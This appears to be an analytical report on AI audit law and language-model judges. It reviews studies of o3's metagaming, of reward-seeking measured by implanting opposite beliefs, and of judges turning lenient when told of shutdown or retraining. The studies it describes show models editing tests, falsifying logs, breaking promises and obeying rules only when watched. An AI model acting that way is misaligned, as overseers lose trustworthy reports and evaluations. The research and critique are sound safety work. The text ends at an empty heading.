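The Act forbids the auditor and the developer to have a financial interest in each other, and forbids the developer to make payment depend on the result. The audit report must describe its methods, list the people involved and carry the lead auditor's signature, and the developer must publish a copy with any necessary redactions. A developer that fails to have the audit done faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for later violations. The Act sets no fine for an auditor who signs a careless report, though that auditor risks their reputation and perhaps liability under other laws.

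California's law regulates the auditors themselves. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), a copy of the statute as enacted in September, counts as an AI auditor any "person, partnership, or corporation" that evaluates AI systems or models for somebody else. From 2029 nobody may sell or conduct an audit of compliance with state law without joining a public registry. Each auditor gets a unique number, which must appear in its advertising. Anyone can report misconduct, and the state keeps the reports for as long as the auditor stays registered, plus ten years. An auditor may not audit its own work, and its staff may not negotiate for a job with the company while they are auditing it. After notice and a chance to put things right, the state can strike an auditor off. (Licensed accountants can meet some of these duties through their own profession's rules.)

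The registry is almost purely a reputation safeguard, because it ties the record to something lasting. However, the statute itself doesn't stop the owners of a firm that the state has struck off from registering a new company, although the agency in charge can write further regulations. An earlier version of another California bill, SB 813, went further on standards. Under that version, according to a California State Assembly analysis, a state commission would have set criteria for AI auditors and procedures for suspending them, which is closer to the regulatory market that Bova and colleagues studied.

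Neither the Illinois Act's duties nor the California statute mentions automated evaluators. A language-model judge cannot register in California or sign a report in Illinois. The laws also don't cover most uses of judges, since a university that uses one to mark research reports is not auditing anyone's legal compliance. But a registered auditor could use a judge to read a developer's safety records, and the auditor would then be responsible for the judge's mistakes, as with any other tool. In Illinois, the auditor would presumably be expected to include the judge in its description of methods.

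Independence is harder to settle, because an auditor's AI judge may run on a model made by the developer it is auditing. The audit firm may have no financial interest in the developer beyond being an ordinary customer, and its staff may be scrupulous, but the developer still trained the model that assesses the evidence. California's ban on any "other interest or relationship" likely to impair independence might cover this, but the Illinois rule on financial interests probably would not.

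Developers may also rely on AI judges when making public statements. Illinois forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but excuses those a developer made in good faith if they were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer who repeats a faulty judge's verdict would therefore have to show that it was reasonable to trust that judge. This is close to applying the negligence standard of Evans and colleagues to the firm, and it gives the firm a reason to test its judges before quoting them.

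### Paying for leniency

The most obvious problem with relying on firms is that they also respond to bad incentives. Bova and colleagues expect AI companies to pay more to regulators who they think will evaluate them favourably, and concede that these payments could outweigh any government reward, but their model leaves this out. As a rough example, if a seller earns 100 for honest service and would lose it if caught being lenient, and a client offers an extra 30 for a forgiving judge, then leniency pays whenever the chance of discovery is below 30%.

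They reply that a market with many regulators is harder to corrupt than a single regulator, because a company would have to win over most of those it deals with. This seems too hopeful where the company chooses its own regulator, because it then needs only one lenient regulator, and competition among regulators will make one easier to find.

The Illinois ban on payment by results addresses only the most direct form of the problem. The developer still hires the auditor anew each year, so the repeated-dealing condition is met here too, but it gives an auditor who wants next year's contract a reason to please the developer. Rating agencies had the same problem, because their fees came from the issuers of the securities they rated. It would help if someone other than the developer chose the auditor, or if the auditor's future work depended on what later checks found.

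Leniency toward a client can be easier to prove when the evaluator is an AI. A human examiner can always say that she liked the report, but an AI evaluator's leniency has to come from somewhere, such as a line in the prompt, a lower pass mark or a round of training. An investigator who has the weights and the prompt can run the evaluator again on the same report, with and without the suspicious line. California's rule that auditors keep the documentation behind their results for ten years could make this possible, if regulators read it to include the prompt and the exact version of the model. Leniency that came from training would be harder to prove, since the investigator would need an earlier version for comparison.

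### Getting from a careful firm to a careful judge

Even an honest firm with a great deal to lose has to make changes that affect its judge's verdicts, such as better training signals, calibration, or instructions that tests have shown to work. Simply telling the judge to be careful is not enough. The instrument view and the training view both apply here, as accounts of what the firm should do once it has a reason to act.

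A firm has options that no change to the model can provide. It can send doubtful cases to a human expert, limit the judge to topics where it has done well, or delay a release. In the university's case, if the judge is wrong about 4% of chemistry reports and 25% of legal ones, the seller can bar its use on legal reports, so customers get fewer wrong verdicts even though the judge has not improved.

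Pressure on a firm can't improve its judge if the firm doesn't know how to improve it. Bova and colleagues accept that if regulators detect far too little, further incentives may not solve the problem, because the task may be too hard. A firm in that position will still respond to a heavy penalty. It may study what the auditors check and train the judge to do well on that, or it may add a disclaimer and sell the same product. If the penalty also covers advertising, the firm may stop claiming that the judge can recognise an invented study, and buyers will at least know that they have to open the sources themselves.

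## Whether trained models act on beliefs about what will be rewarded

Reinforcement learning might give a model only habits, or it might also give it a disposition to work out what its grader will reward. This determines whether a firm can make its judge more careful just by telling it about audits. A grader is whatever scores a model's work. For a report writer it is the judge, and for a judge in training it is the process that checks verdicts against labels. Two studies from 2026 looked for a disposition to work out what the grader will reward in models that write programs and carry out tasks.

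### Reasoning about the grader

Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, studied o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. Schoen works at Apollo Research, which studies scheming by AI systems, and Nitishinskaya works at OpenAI. In tabletop games, "metagaming" means choosing a move using knowledge from outside the game. Schoen and Nitishinskaya use the word for a model's reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the task as described. For example, a model asked to repair a program might reason about whether hidden tests will run after it submits its answer, which counts as metagaming whether or not the tests exist.

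The researchers examined part of o3's reinforcement learning for capabilities, which came before any safety training. The model writes out its reasoning before it acts, so an automated monitor could read the reasoning and flag metagaming. The result is the share of samples flagged, which depends on the monitor's judgment and on what the model writes down.

Some of the test tasks tempted the model to misbehave, for instance by falsifying a log to avoid a penalty, and others were hard engineering problems. Metagaming rose on both kinds of task over the course of training. A narrower kind of reasoning, in which the model suspects it is being tested on whether it behaves as its developers intend, rose from 2% to 20.6% of samples on the tempting tasks, although OpenAI had not trained it on such tasks. This suspicion stayed at zero on the engineering problems throughout training.

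On the log task, metagaming rose steadily while the reasoning stayed about the same length, which suggests that the rise wasn't just a side effect of longer reasoning. The incentives in the task also affected how much the model reasoned about being evaluated. In one quiz, researchers told the model in the prompt that it was in an evaluation and that a score above a threshold would block its deployment. Over training, the model reasoned much more about being evaluated. When the researchers changed the rule so that a score *below* the threshold would block deployment, the increase disappeared. Both prompts mentioned an evaluation, a threshold and deployment, so those words alone can't explain the difference.

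In another task, the model answered a private survey that would decide what powers it received later, then had to give a copy to a safety board that could refuse it those powers. As training went on, the model reasoned more about oversight and about what might earn reward, but it misbehaved about as often at the end as at the start.

Safety training then had uneven effects. On the log task, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misbehaviour from 95.2% to 0.7%. On an impossible programming task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. On the quiz, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and misbehaviour from 1.7% to 10.8%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet say whether the fall on the log task means the model learned to behave for the intended reasons or just stopped writing down its reasoning about oversight.

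Metagaming was rare in ordinary use. The researchers confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled conversations from OpenAI's internal coding traffic and about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies. According to a footnote in the version OpenAI published, the model did not get significantly better during this training at telling real transcripts from test ones when asked. It may have become more inclined to think about evaluation without getting better at recognising it.

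### Two copies with opposite beliefs

A model can reason about its grader and then ignore it, or follow its grader's wishes without mentioning them. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) therefore changed what models believed about the grader and measured how the models behaved. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends causally on its beliefs about what the grader prefers.

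The researchers trained the model on thousands of invented documents, including news articles, company memos and academic papers, that treated the grader's preference as an established fact. They didn't state the preference in the prompt because a capable model may not believe an odd claim there, or may recognise a test and do what it thinks the tester wants. The documents described what the grader rewards but never showed an AI model acting on it, because the trained model could then have copied that behaviour without being influenced by what the grader rewards.

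Their early attempts used documents about one authority at a time and failed. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain programming style, concluded that the leadership would want to obey the law, and adopted the style. Similarly, a model that reads that graders like a style may infer that users like it too and adopt it to please them.

The solution was to make two authorities disagree. Python programmers can build a list with an explicit loop or with a compact expression called a list comprehension. One copy of the model reads that the grader wants comprehensions and users want loops. Another copy reads the reverse. Both then solve the same programming problems, and the measure is

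grader gap = (rate of comprehensions when the grader wants them) − (rate of comprehensions when users want them)

If the first copy uses comprehensions in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that sided with users would have a negative gap, and one that ignored both would have a gap near zero.

The researchers repeated this with two other style choices, whether to use single or double quotation marks and whether code should handle errors gracefully or stop at once. They compared four authorities in opposing pairs: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. The law was a control, since there is little reason for it to affect how a model writes code. About 4,600 documents described each authority's preference, and the researchers matched the documents on the two sides for length, variety and tone.

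Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on models whose loyalties they knew. They trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, each to please a different authority: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method identified the right authority every time. For example, the copy trained to please the grader favoured it over users by a gap of 81 points. On three other tests, however, the copy trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers blame that copy's training, because the original model already leaned towards the grader. The method itself might also favour the grader somewhat, in which case a change in the gap would be more trustworthy than its size.

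### What changed during training

The main experiment used four checkpoints, or saved versions, from the o3 training run that Schoen and Nitishinskaya had studied. It required 36 separately trained copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of six pairs of authorities, three choices of style and two directions. Each copy took 14 programming tests.

Averaged over the tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early to the late checkpoints, whichever authority opposed the grader. The growth was clear on the short Python problems and on a test that involved a promise, but smaller and less certain on two of the others. When the tests set users, the leadership and European law against one another, the gaps stayed flat or changed little by comparison. If later checkpoints had simply become more obedient to anything they read, those gaps should have grown too. The researchers also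 checked whether later checkpoints might absorb the documents better, or remember them more often because they reason for longer, and concluded that neither adequately explained the results.

Quotation marks are harmless, so they ran a further experiment on honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor never to use a certain editing tool, and could complete its programming task only by using it. One copy had read that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other had read the reverse. They broke the promise at these rates:

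| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Percentage points can mislead when rates are near 0% or 100%, so the study mainly uses log-odds, which are ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) for a rate *p*. On this scale the early gap is about 0.7 and the late gap about 4.2. A second test, in which the model had to falsify reports to avoid bad consequences, showed the same pattern.

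Before reading any documents, the late checkpoint already broke its promise about as often as the copy in the 87% cell, so the belief that the grader rewards finishing changed little. Nearly all of the gap came from the belief that the grader rewards honesty, which made the model keep its promise in 91% of cases even though the documents said the leadership wanted the task finished. This could encourage somebody who hopes to make a judge careful by telling it about audits, but the same tendency to act on beliefs about reward could also make the judge careless.

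A final comparison used versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 that Redwood Research had trained to cheat. During reinforcement learning on programming tasks, both had learned to edit the tests that were supposed to check their work. On the choice between comprehensions and loops, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 points for the cheating version, while for Kimi K2.5 it rose only from 2 to 15 points. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the cheating models had apparently learned something broader than how to do that. These figures fit Redwood Research's earlier impression that the training had affected gpt-oss-120b more strongly than Kimi K2.5.

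### Why this is closer to a causal test

On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two of the o3 checkpoints wrote about their graders in 30–32% of transcripts but took final actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%, so someone who read only the reasoning would have missed some of those actions. On the survey task, the same reader would have seen much more reasoning about oversight and might have wrongly expected behaviour to change.

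The two copies of the model in Højmark and colleagues' experiment start from the same weights, read about the same two authorities and the same two styles, and face the same problems. They differ only in which authority they believe wants which style, so a consistent difference between their programs is strong evidence that this belief affected what they wrote. Each copy learned about the authorities' preferences from documents, and nobody rewarded the programs it wrote during the test.

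This result counts against the claim that reinforcement learning leaves only fixed habits, because a fixed habit of breaking promises would not disappear when the model came to believe that honesty would be rewarded. The result doesn't refute Turner's predictions, since doing what a grader prefers differs from trying to influence the reward signal.

The gap is also weak evidence of why the model sides with the grader. Højmark and colleagues deliberately group a model that wants approval for its own sake with one that wants it to avoid modification. Of the three judges with identical training records, both the one that wants to agree with its checker and the one that wants to stay in use would probably show a gap. Training may even have taught the late checkpoint to treat any mention of a grader's preference as an instruction, without considering reward. Researchers could test this with a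 third set of documents that also say a technician discards the grader's scores, which would work the same way as the notice about a deleted mark.

The researchers note several limitations. They had to revise the documents and the training recipe many times before the method worked reliably, so if a new model showed no gap, the documents might be at fault. Models sometimes recalled an implanted belief when asked but didn't use it during a task. Training on the documents may have changed the models in other ways, and the researchers did not compare them broadly with the originals. The evidence for growth comes from one training run, mostly on short, simple programming tasks, and its checkpoints had no safety training. More capable models may also notice that a belief has been implanted.

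### Is it only good reading?

Critics of the metagaming study argue that it treats ordinary inference as suspicious. A language model receives only text, so to respond well it has to infer who wrote the text and what they wanted. If the writer plans to grade the answer, the grading is part of what the writer wants. An examiner asked to mark a report will wonder what the marks are for and who will see them, and no one would accuse her of gaming the task. Whether such thoughts fall outside a model's task depends on what the writer had in mind, and the model can work that out only by thinking about the writer.

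In one published transcript, for example, the prompt shows the model a piece of text and asks whether the text is part of a process developers use to oversee the model's behaviour. The model tries to work out which collection of test questions the text came from. But the prompt had asked about the text's origin, so it is hard to say which thoughts would count as part of the task.

The critics also point to everyday experience. Models that cheat on graded tests often do ordinary programming work as asked. Many of their annoying faults, such as stock phrases, persist even after a user has explained that they don't win his approval. A model seeking approval would have changed its approach, so these faults look like reflexes. On this account, models flexibly pursue reward mainly when a task looks like an exam.

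The researchers accept that their definition is loose. They never claimed that metagaming is harmful in itself, and they say they chose the confusing transcript to show how tangled such reasoning can get. But they say many cases are clear. In some, nothing in the task mentions monitoring, yet the model decides against breaking a rule because a monitor might catch it. A developer would want the model to follow the rule because it is a rule. The researchers also disagree about everyday experience, since other users report that models cheat fairly regularly in ordinary programming.

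The critics are right that metagaming is poor evidence about motives, because any model that reads carefully will think about graders, and better readers will do so more often. Their argument is much weaker against the experiment with opposite beliefs. Skilful inference could explain how a model works out what the grader will reward, but the late checkpoint also had documents describing what OpenAI's leadership wanted, and it did what the grader would reward instead. A critic can accept this result and still say that the behaviour is confined to tasks that resemble training. Højmark and colleagues partly agree, because they treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of task and make no claims about other kinds.

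### When training would favour it

A simple calculation shows why the variety of training tasks may matter. Suppose that in a share *p* of its attempts a model reasons about what the grader wants, and earns an average reward *r*. In its other attempts it uses skills specific to the task, and earns *s*. Its average reward is

*p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × *s*

Assume that training raises this average by adjusting the log-odds of *p* and *s*, while *r* stays fixed. The usual rule for such adjustments moves each quantity in proportion to its effect on the average:

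push on *p*: *p* × (1 − *p*) × (*r* − *s*)

push on *s*: (1 − *p*) × *s* × (1 − *s*)

Suppose *r* is 0.8, *s* starts at 0.2 and *p* starts at 0.1%. Reasoning about the grader earns four times as much reward at first, but the model almost never does it. Nearly every attempt improves the specific skill instead, so *s* catches up with *r* while *p* is still barely above 0.1%.

If each kind of task has its own specific skill, but the habit of reasoning about the grader carries over to all of them, then training on every kind of task raises *p*. With 100 kinds, *p* ends at about 0.16%, and with 250 it ends at about 4%. With 300 it rises to nearly 100%, because reasoning about the grader becomes common before the specific skills do. If *p* starts ten times lower, reaching that level takes roughly ten times as many kinds of task.

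These thresholds depend entirely on the assumptions. If the specific skills carried over as well as reasoning about the grader, variety would give that reasoning no advantage. If the reasoning did not earn more reward at the start, it would not spread at all. In the behavioural selection model, training keeps patterns that earn reward. The calculation adds that a useful pattern can lose because it starts out rare.

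### The same experiment on a judge

Neither study tested its models as evaluators. The models wrote programs, answered questions, filed reports and made promises. A model that chooses quotation marks to please a grader might still judge other people's programs on their merits. Or it might be even more sensitive to a grader's preferences when judging, since much of judging is predicting what an expert would approve of.

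Højmark and colleagues' method could settle this with few changes. The experimenter would prepare pairs of research reports that are equally good but differ in a neutral feature, such as whether citations appear in the text or in footnotes. One copy of a judge would read documents in which judges are scored higher for choosing reports with in-text citations, while the university that uses the judge prefers footnotes. The other copy would read documents with these two preferences swapped. Both would then judge the same pairs, with nothing about rewards in the prompt. Over 300 pairs, the first copy might choose the report with in-text citations 70% of the time and the second 40%. Chance alone would very rarely produce a gap that large.

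The controls could follow the original study. Some copies would read about a disagreement between the university and an irrelevant authority, to see whether the judge follows whatever it reads. Others would first learn to please one known authority, to check that the method can identify that authority. The experimenter should also test the judge before and after its training on verdicts. If people who see evaluators as instruments are right, the gap should be close to zero both times. If training on verdicts teaches a judge to work out what its scorers want, the gap should grow.

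A judge that learns that experts reward low marks for a certain kind of report may reasonably conclude that such reports are bad. It would then change its marks because of what it had learned about quality, not to earn the reward. Programmers don't raise this problem, because telling a programmer that graders like double quotes gives it no reason to think that double quotes are better. To prevent the problem with judges, the documents would have to describe the scoring process as mistaken. For example, one copy of the judge could read that the scorers never open the sources and reward high marks for any report with many citations, while the university wants invented sources marked down. The other copy would read that the scorers open every source, while the university cares only about the number of citations.

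This version would also matter more in practice. Each copy would judge reports that contain a known number of invented studies, and the experimenter would count how many it marks down. If both copies marked down the same number, that would suggest that beliefs about scoring do not affect how carefully this judge works, provided both could recall what they had read. If the copy that expects the sources to be opened marked down many more, that would mean the judge could detect invented studies all along, and that how carefully it works depends on whether it expects anyone to check.

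## Whether judges change their verdicts when told the consequences

A simpler way to test a judge's sensitivity to consequences is to state them in its prompt. *Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) did this with three judges of AI safety. When the prompt mentioned what low or high scores would mean for the model being evaluated, the judges passed slightly more responses as safe. The shift is probably real, but it is smaller than the published summary suggests. The experiment also cannot show whether the judges were responding to the consequences or to the wording.

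### One set of responses, four prompts

Gupta and colleagues collected 1,520 responses before any judging began and did not change them afterwards. Of these, 600 answered questions from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. Another 600 answered questions from WildGuard, a collection of real attempts to get harmful answers out of models. The other 320 answered questions from MT-Bench, a test of ordinary chat ability.

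The responses were split evenly among four types: helpful and safe, refusals, openly harmful, and ambiguous. One ambiguous response, about household chemicals, accurately describes which products react to give off dangerous vapours but leaves out the safety advice. Whether a judge calls it unsafe or merely informative may depend on how cautious the judge is.

The judges were Qwen2.5-72B, DeepSeek-V3 and a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1 that writes out its reasoning before answering. All three are open models, and none is among today's most capable. Each judge received a question and a response and had to return a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe", a score from 1 to 5 and a one-sentence reason.

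In the baseline condition, the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before the task) told the judge only that it was a helpful AI assistant. The other conditions added a short notice. In one, models with consistently low scores would have to undergo retraining. In another, low scores would lead to permanent shutdown. In the last, models with consistently high safety scores would go out to millions of users. Every judge marked every response under all four prompts, which makes 1,520 × 4 × 3 = 18,240 judgments. The measure is

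shift = (% judged unsafe with the notice) − (% judged unsafe at baseline)

so a negative shift means that the notice made the judge more lenient.

Gupta and colleagues most emphasise DeepSeek-R1's result on the ambiguous HarmBench responses. It labelled 33.1% of them unsafe at baseline and 23.3% when the prompt mentioned wide release, a fall of 9.8 points, or 30% of the original rate. (Their discussion at one point misattributes this figure to the shutdown notice.) They also searched DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning for any mention of the consequences and found none. They conclude that all three judges are consistently biased towards leniency, and that a developer could not detect this bias by reading a judge's reasoning.

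### Recomputing the shifts

Gupta and colleagues summarise the results as nine averages, one for each judge and notice, which they describe as covering both HarmBench and WildGuard. Averaging the figures in their own appendix gives smaller shifts:

| Judge and notice | Published average | HarmBench only | WildGuard only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, retraining | −2.5 | −2.5 | −0.2 | −1.3 |
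| Qwen2.5, shutdown | −3.0 | −3.0 | +0.7 | −1.2 |
| Qwen2.5, release | −2.7 | −2.7 | +0.8 | −0.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1, retraining | −3.1 | −3.9 | −1.3 | −2.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1, shutdown | −2.2 | −2.0 | −1.5 | −1.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1, release | −2.8 | −2.8 | +2.2 | −0.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3, retraining | −3.3 | −3.3 | −1.8 | −2.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3, shutdown | −2.6 | −1.0 | −1.2 | −1.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3, release | −3.5 | −3.0 | −1.8 | −2.4 |

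All three published figures for Qwen2.5 match the HarmBench results alone, so they may omit WildGuard by accident. Including WildGuard changes the overall average from −2.9 points to −1.6. Every combined figure is still negative, so the correction doesn't eliminate the leniency, but most of it comes from HarmBench, where the average shift is −2.7 points, compared with −0.5 on WildGuard.

The main result does not hold across datasets. With the same release notice, DeepSeek-R1 became slightly stricter on WildGuard, calling 37.2% of the ambiguous responses unsafe, up from 34.9% at baseline. On MT-Bench, the judges mostly became more lenient towards ambiguous responses (by 12.5 points for DeepSeek-V3 with the release notice) but stricter towards refusals (by 11.3 points for the same judge with the shutdown notice). It is odd to rate a refusal to answer an ordinary question for safety, and the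 judges called more than half of these refusals unsafe even at baseline.

Gupta and colleagues also compare 72 unsafe rates with their baselines (three judges, three notices, four kinds of response, two datasets). They report that 58 of the shifts are lenient, which would happen by chance less than one time in a thousand. Their appendix shows 56, including ten shifts of exactly zero. Zeros should not count as lenient, because a judge that ignored every notice would then be lenient in every comparison. Without the zeros, 46 shifts are lenient and 16 are strict.

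That is still lopsided, but the comparisons are not independent because all three notices share one baseline. If the baseline came out slightly high by chance, all three will look lenient. Averaging over the notices leaves 24 comparisons, of which 17 are lenient, 5 strict and 2 unchanged. Ignoring the two ties, a split at least that uneven in the lenient direction would arise by chance about once in 120 times. Something probably did move the verdicts, though the evidence is weaker than the published test suggests.

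Some details also need explaining. The results for DeepSeek-R1 cover only 3,460 of the 4,560 judgments it should have made with a notice, although Gupta and colleagues report extracting a verdict every time. Their significance tests also imply that verdicts changed with surprising consistency. With the retraining notice, the number of ambiguous HarmBench responses that DeepSeek-R1 judged unsafe fell from about 49 to 39. For the reported significance level (below 0.01) to be right, at most two responses can have changed from safe to unsafe. More verdicts should have changed in both directions, since the judge's output was partly random and the material was borderline.

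Leniency can also reduce mistakes. Qwen2.5 wrongly called 10% of the safe HarmBench responses unsafe at baseline, but only 7.3% with a notice. Averaged over both safety datasets, the notices lowered the unsafe rate by 0.9 points for safe responses, 1.5 for openly harmful ones and 3.6 for ambiguous ones. The judges were therefore almost as good as before at telling clear harm from clear safety. They mainly required more evidence before calling a response unsafe, which is the sort of change that Tetlock and Mellers expect from pressure on human analysts.

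### How much verdicts change on an identical rerun

A judge can also change its verdicts when the prompt stays the same. On commercial servers, this often happens even with the "temperature" set to zero, which makes a model choose its most likely next word every time. Many developers assume that this setting makes verdicts repeatable. The variation may come from tiny rounding differences that depend on which other requests the server is handling.

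In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 questions, using the same version of the judge at temperature zero. She ran the default setup three times on one day. The overall score moved by only about a point, but on average 21.2% of individual outcomes changed between two runs. Between the first two runs, 56 outcomes moved towards one model and 49 towards the other, so the changes nearly cancelled out.

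Her rate is high because the two models were closely matched, each outcome combined two verdicts (one for each order of the answers), and a move into or out of a tie counted as a change. In setups that asked for a verdict without reasoning, only 2% to 7% of outcomes changed. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times each at temperature zero, and 0.13% to 9.7% of verdicts flipped, depending mainly on the judge.

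None of these rates can be compared directly with a shift of 9.8 points, because they count changes in both directions, while Gupta and colleagues measure the net result. If a share *f* of *N* verdicts flip on a rerun, and each flip is equally likely to go either way, the standard deviation of the net shift is

100 × √(*f* / *N*) percentage points

With 150 responses, the standard deviation of the change between two identical runs is 1.8 points if 5% of verdicts flip on a rerun and 3.8 points if 21.2% do. At the higher rate, a given comparison would show a fall of 9.8 points by chance about once in 200 times. But Gupta and colleagues highlighted the largest fall among 18 comparisons on ambiguous material, and the chance of at least one that large is about 8%. If only 10% of verdicts flip, chance is a very poor explanation for the fall. The rate for DeepSeek-R1 here is unknown because Gupta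 and colleagues did not rerun the baseline. Doing so for all three judges would have taken 4,560 more judgments, a quarter of what they had already collected.

Rerun noise is a worse explanation for the overall average. Even if 21.2% of verdicts flipped on a rerun, the average over all 72 comparisons would have a standard deviation of only about 0.6 points, allowing for the shared baselines. The recomputed average of −1.6 points is well outside the range that such noise would normally produce.

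However, noise could help explain why verdicts on the ambiguous responses changed most. In Yorke's experiment, 43% of the outcomes changed on a rerun when another run had produced a tie, compared with about 5% when it had produced a strong preference for one answer. Gupta and colleagues suggest that context can decide the verdict where a judge is least confident. That may be right, but random variation between identical runs can also decide it in those cases.

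Yorke recommends measuring any change of prompt against this background by taking the share of outcomes that differ between two setups and subtracting the average share that changes when each setup is repeated. Under instructions that put accuracy first, 26.9% of outcomes differed from those under the default. The two setups' own reruns changed 21.2% and 19.3% of outcomes, so the excess is about 6.7 points. The same calculation would show how many verdicts a notice about consequences changed beyond those that would have changed anyway.

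### Wording without consequences

Even a shift well beyond rerun noise might not be a response to the consequences. Each of Gupta and colleagues' notices starts with the heading "IMPORTANT CONTEXT" and describes the purpose of the evaluation before stating what will happen to models. The shutdown notice, for instance, calls the evaluation a critical safety audit. The baseline prompt contains none of this, so the heading or the word "audit" could have caused the shift. A proper control would keep the heading and the description but replace the consequence with a routine detail, such as where the results will be stored.

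*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) shows how much ordinary wording can affect a judge's verdicts. In its experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 assessed six models' responses to 400 HarmBench requests under twelve different judge prompts. The prompts all used the same definition of harm and varied the judging instructions, not the consequences of a verdict. Rephrasing alone changed the share of DeepSeek-V3's responses judged harmful by up to 20.1 percentage points. Across the six models, this maximum change averaged 10.8 points. Prompts that described the judge as a "seasoned content safety specialist" tended to produce stricter verdicts than those that described it as a "senior AI safety evaluator".

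These swings somewhat exaggerate the comparison, because they measure the gap between the strictest and most lenient of three phrasings, and because Zhang rewrote whole prompts, whereas Gupta and colleagues added two sentences and a heading. But an average shift of 2.7 points on HarmBench is still small next to them. The fact that all three notices shifted verdicts in the same direction adds little evidence that the consequences, rather than the wording, caused the shift, since the notices share a heading and much of their vocabulary.

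Gupta and colleagues argue against this explanation. They say that in ordinary prompt sensitivity, a model's reasoning changes along with its behaviour, whereas their judge's reasoning never mentioned the consequences. They take this omission as a sign of something different, which they call implicit evaluation faking.

But judges often don't mention influences that have nothing to do with consequences. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) asked six models to choose between pairs of answers. They attached an invented label to each answer, such as the year it was written or its author's education, then swapped the labels without changing the answers. On factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 30 percentage points more often when it was dated 2025 and the second was dated 1950 than when the dates were swapped. It never mentioned the dates in its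 reasons. On creative writing, the difference for Claude 3 Haiku was 71 points, and it never mentioned the dates either.

A date can help show whether a factual answer is out of date, so some of this is reasonable, but it is harder to defend for short stories. The labels carried no threat or reward, yet judges still changed their choices without acknowledging why. Some judges did acknowledge the dates. Qwen3-235B cited them in 57% of its reasons on factual questions and was still swayed by 32 points. So when a judge doesn't say why it changed its verdict, we can't tell from that whether it was responding to consequences or just to a cue.

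The search for mentions may also be unreliable. Gupta and colleagues used a list of words and phrases, including "retrain", "shut down", "production" and "consequence", which would miss a judge that reasoned about the model being "switched off". It is more puzzling that nothing matched at all. DeepSeek-R1 wrote its reasoning about thousands of responses, many of them harmful, and would be expected to mention the production of a drug or the consequences of a crime at least occasionally. This is a reason to check whether the search program was reading the reasoning properly. Having people read a few hundred of the transcripts would settle both doubts.

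### The deployment paradox

The release notice made judges more lenient on average, as the shutdown notice did. Gupta and colleagues had expected the notice to make judges stricter, since passing an unsafe model would expose millions of people to it. They call this result the deployment paradox and take it as evidence that the judges were not reasoning about consequences. They suggest that training has made models avoid conflict in any evaluation that seems important.

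The recomputed figures weaken the paradox. DeepSeek-R1's average shift with the release notice is only −0.3 points, and on WildGuard it became stricter towards all four kinds of response.

The larger difficulty is that a judge reasoning about consequences could have behaved this way. If it favours the model under evaluation, it should be lenient in both conditions, because a verdict of "safe" protects the model from shutdown in one and helps it reach millions of users in the other. Similarly, a human examiner who likes a student will be generous whether the mark decides an expulsion or a prize. The results look paradoxical only if the judge cares mainly about the public. In all three notices, a better score leads to a better outcome for the model, or a worse score leads to a worse one, so the experiment never makes leniency bad for the model.

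An experimenter could separate the explanations by reversing the rule. In the new conditions, models with *high* safety scores would be shut down, perhaps because researchers want to keep the dangerous ones for study, or models with *low* scores would go to millions of users. The predictions for a borderline response are then:

| Rule in the prompt | Judge favours the model | Judge protects the public | Judge reacts to solemn wording |
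|---|---|---|---|
| Low scores bring shutdown | Lenient | Strict | Lenient |
| High scores bring wide release | Lenient | Strict | Lenient |
| High scores bring shutdown | Strict | Lenient | Lenient |
| Low scores bring wide release | Strict | Lenient | Lenient |

A judge that aims only for accuracy would not shift in any row. Real judges might respond to both the wording of a notice and the consequences it states, and simple arithmetic can separate the two effects. Suppose a judge calls 35% of ambiguous responses unsafe at baseline, 28% under the two original rules and 34% under the two reversed ones. The average with a notice is 31%, so the wording accounts for a fall of 4 points. The rate is 3 points below that average under the original rules and 3 points above it under the reversed ones, so the stated consequences account for a further 3 points in the model's favour.

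A judge may not believe the reversed rules because they are strange. The experimenter could use Højmark and colleagues' training documents to make them believable. A judge might also read a rule as a hint about how to mark. The experimenter could test for that by adding the notice that a technician will delete the mark.

*Stability vs. Manipulability* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) shows how much a reversal of this kind can change a conclusion. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each chose between two answers in 100 pairs, then received a follow-up message challenging the choice. Repeating the original question changed 2 of 200 choices, and neutrally asking the judge to reconsider changed none. Arguing for whichever answer the judge had rejected reversed 49% of choices, which made the judges appear easy for anyone to steer.

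In that design, however, every reversal also counts as a move towards the answer that the challenger wanted. Dutta and Moharir therefore ran a second version in which the challenge named an answer regardless of what the judge had chosen. Judges still reversed 19.4% of their choices, but they ended up with the named answer in 49.4% of cases, compared with 51.3% after neutral reconsideration. The challenge changed their choices without making them more likely to pick the named answer. Gupta and colleagues' experiment resembles the first version. A design like the second could show whether stated consequences move a judge towards a particular verdict or only make its verdicts less stable.

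### Consequences for the judge itself

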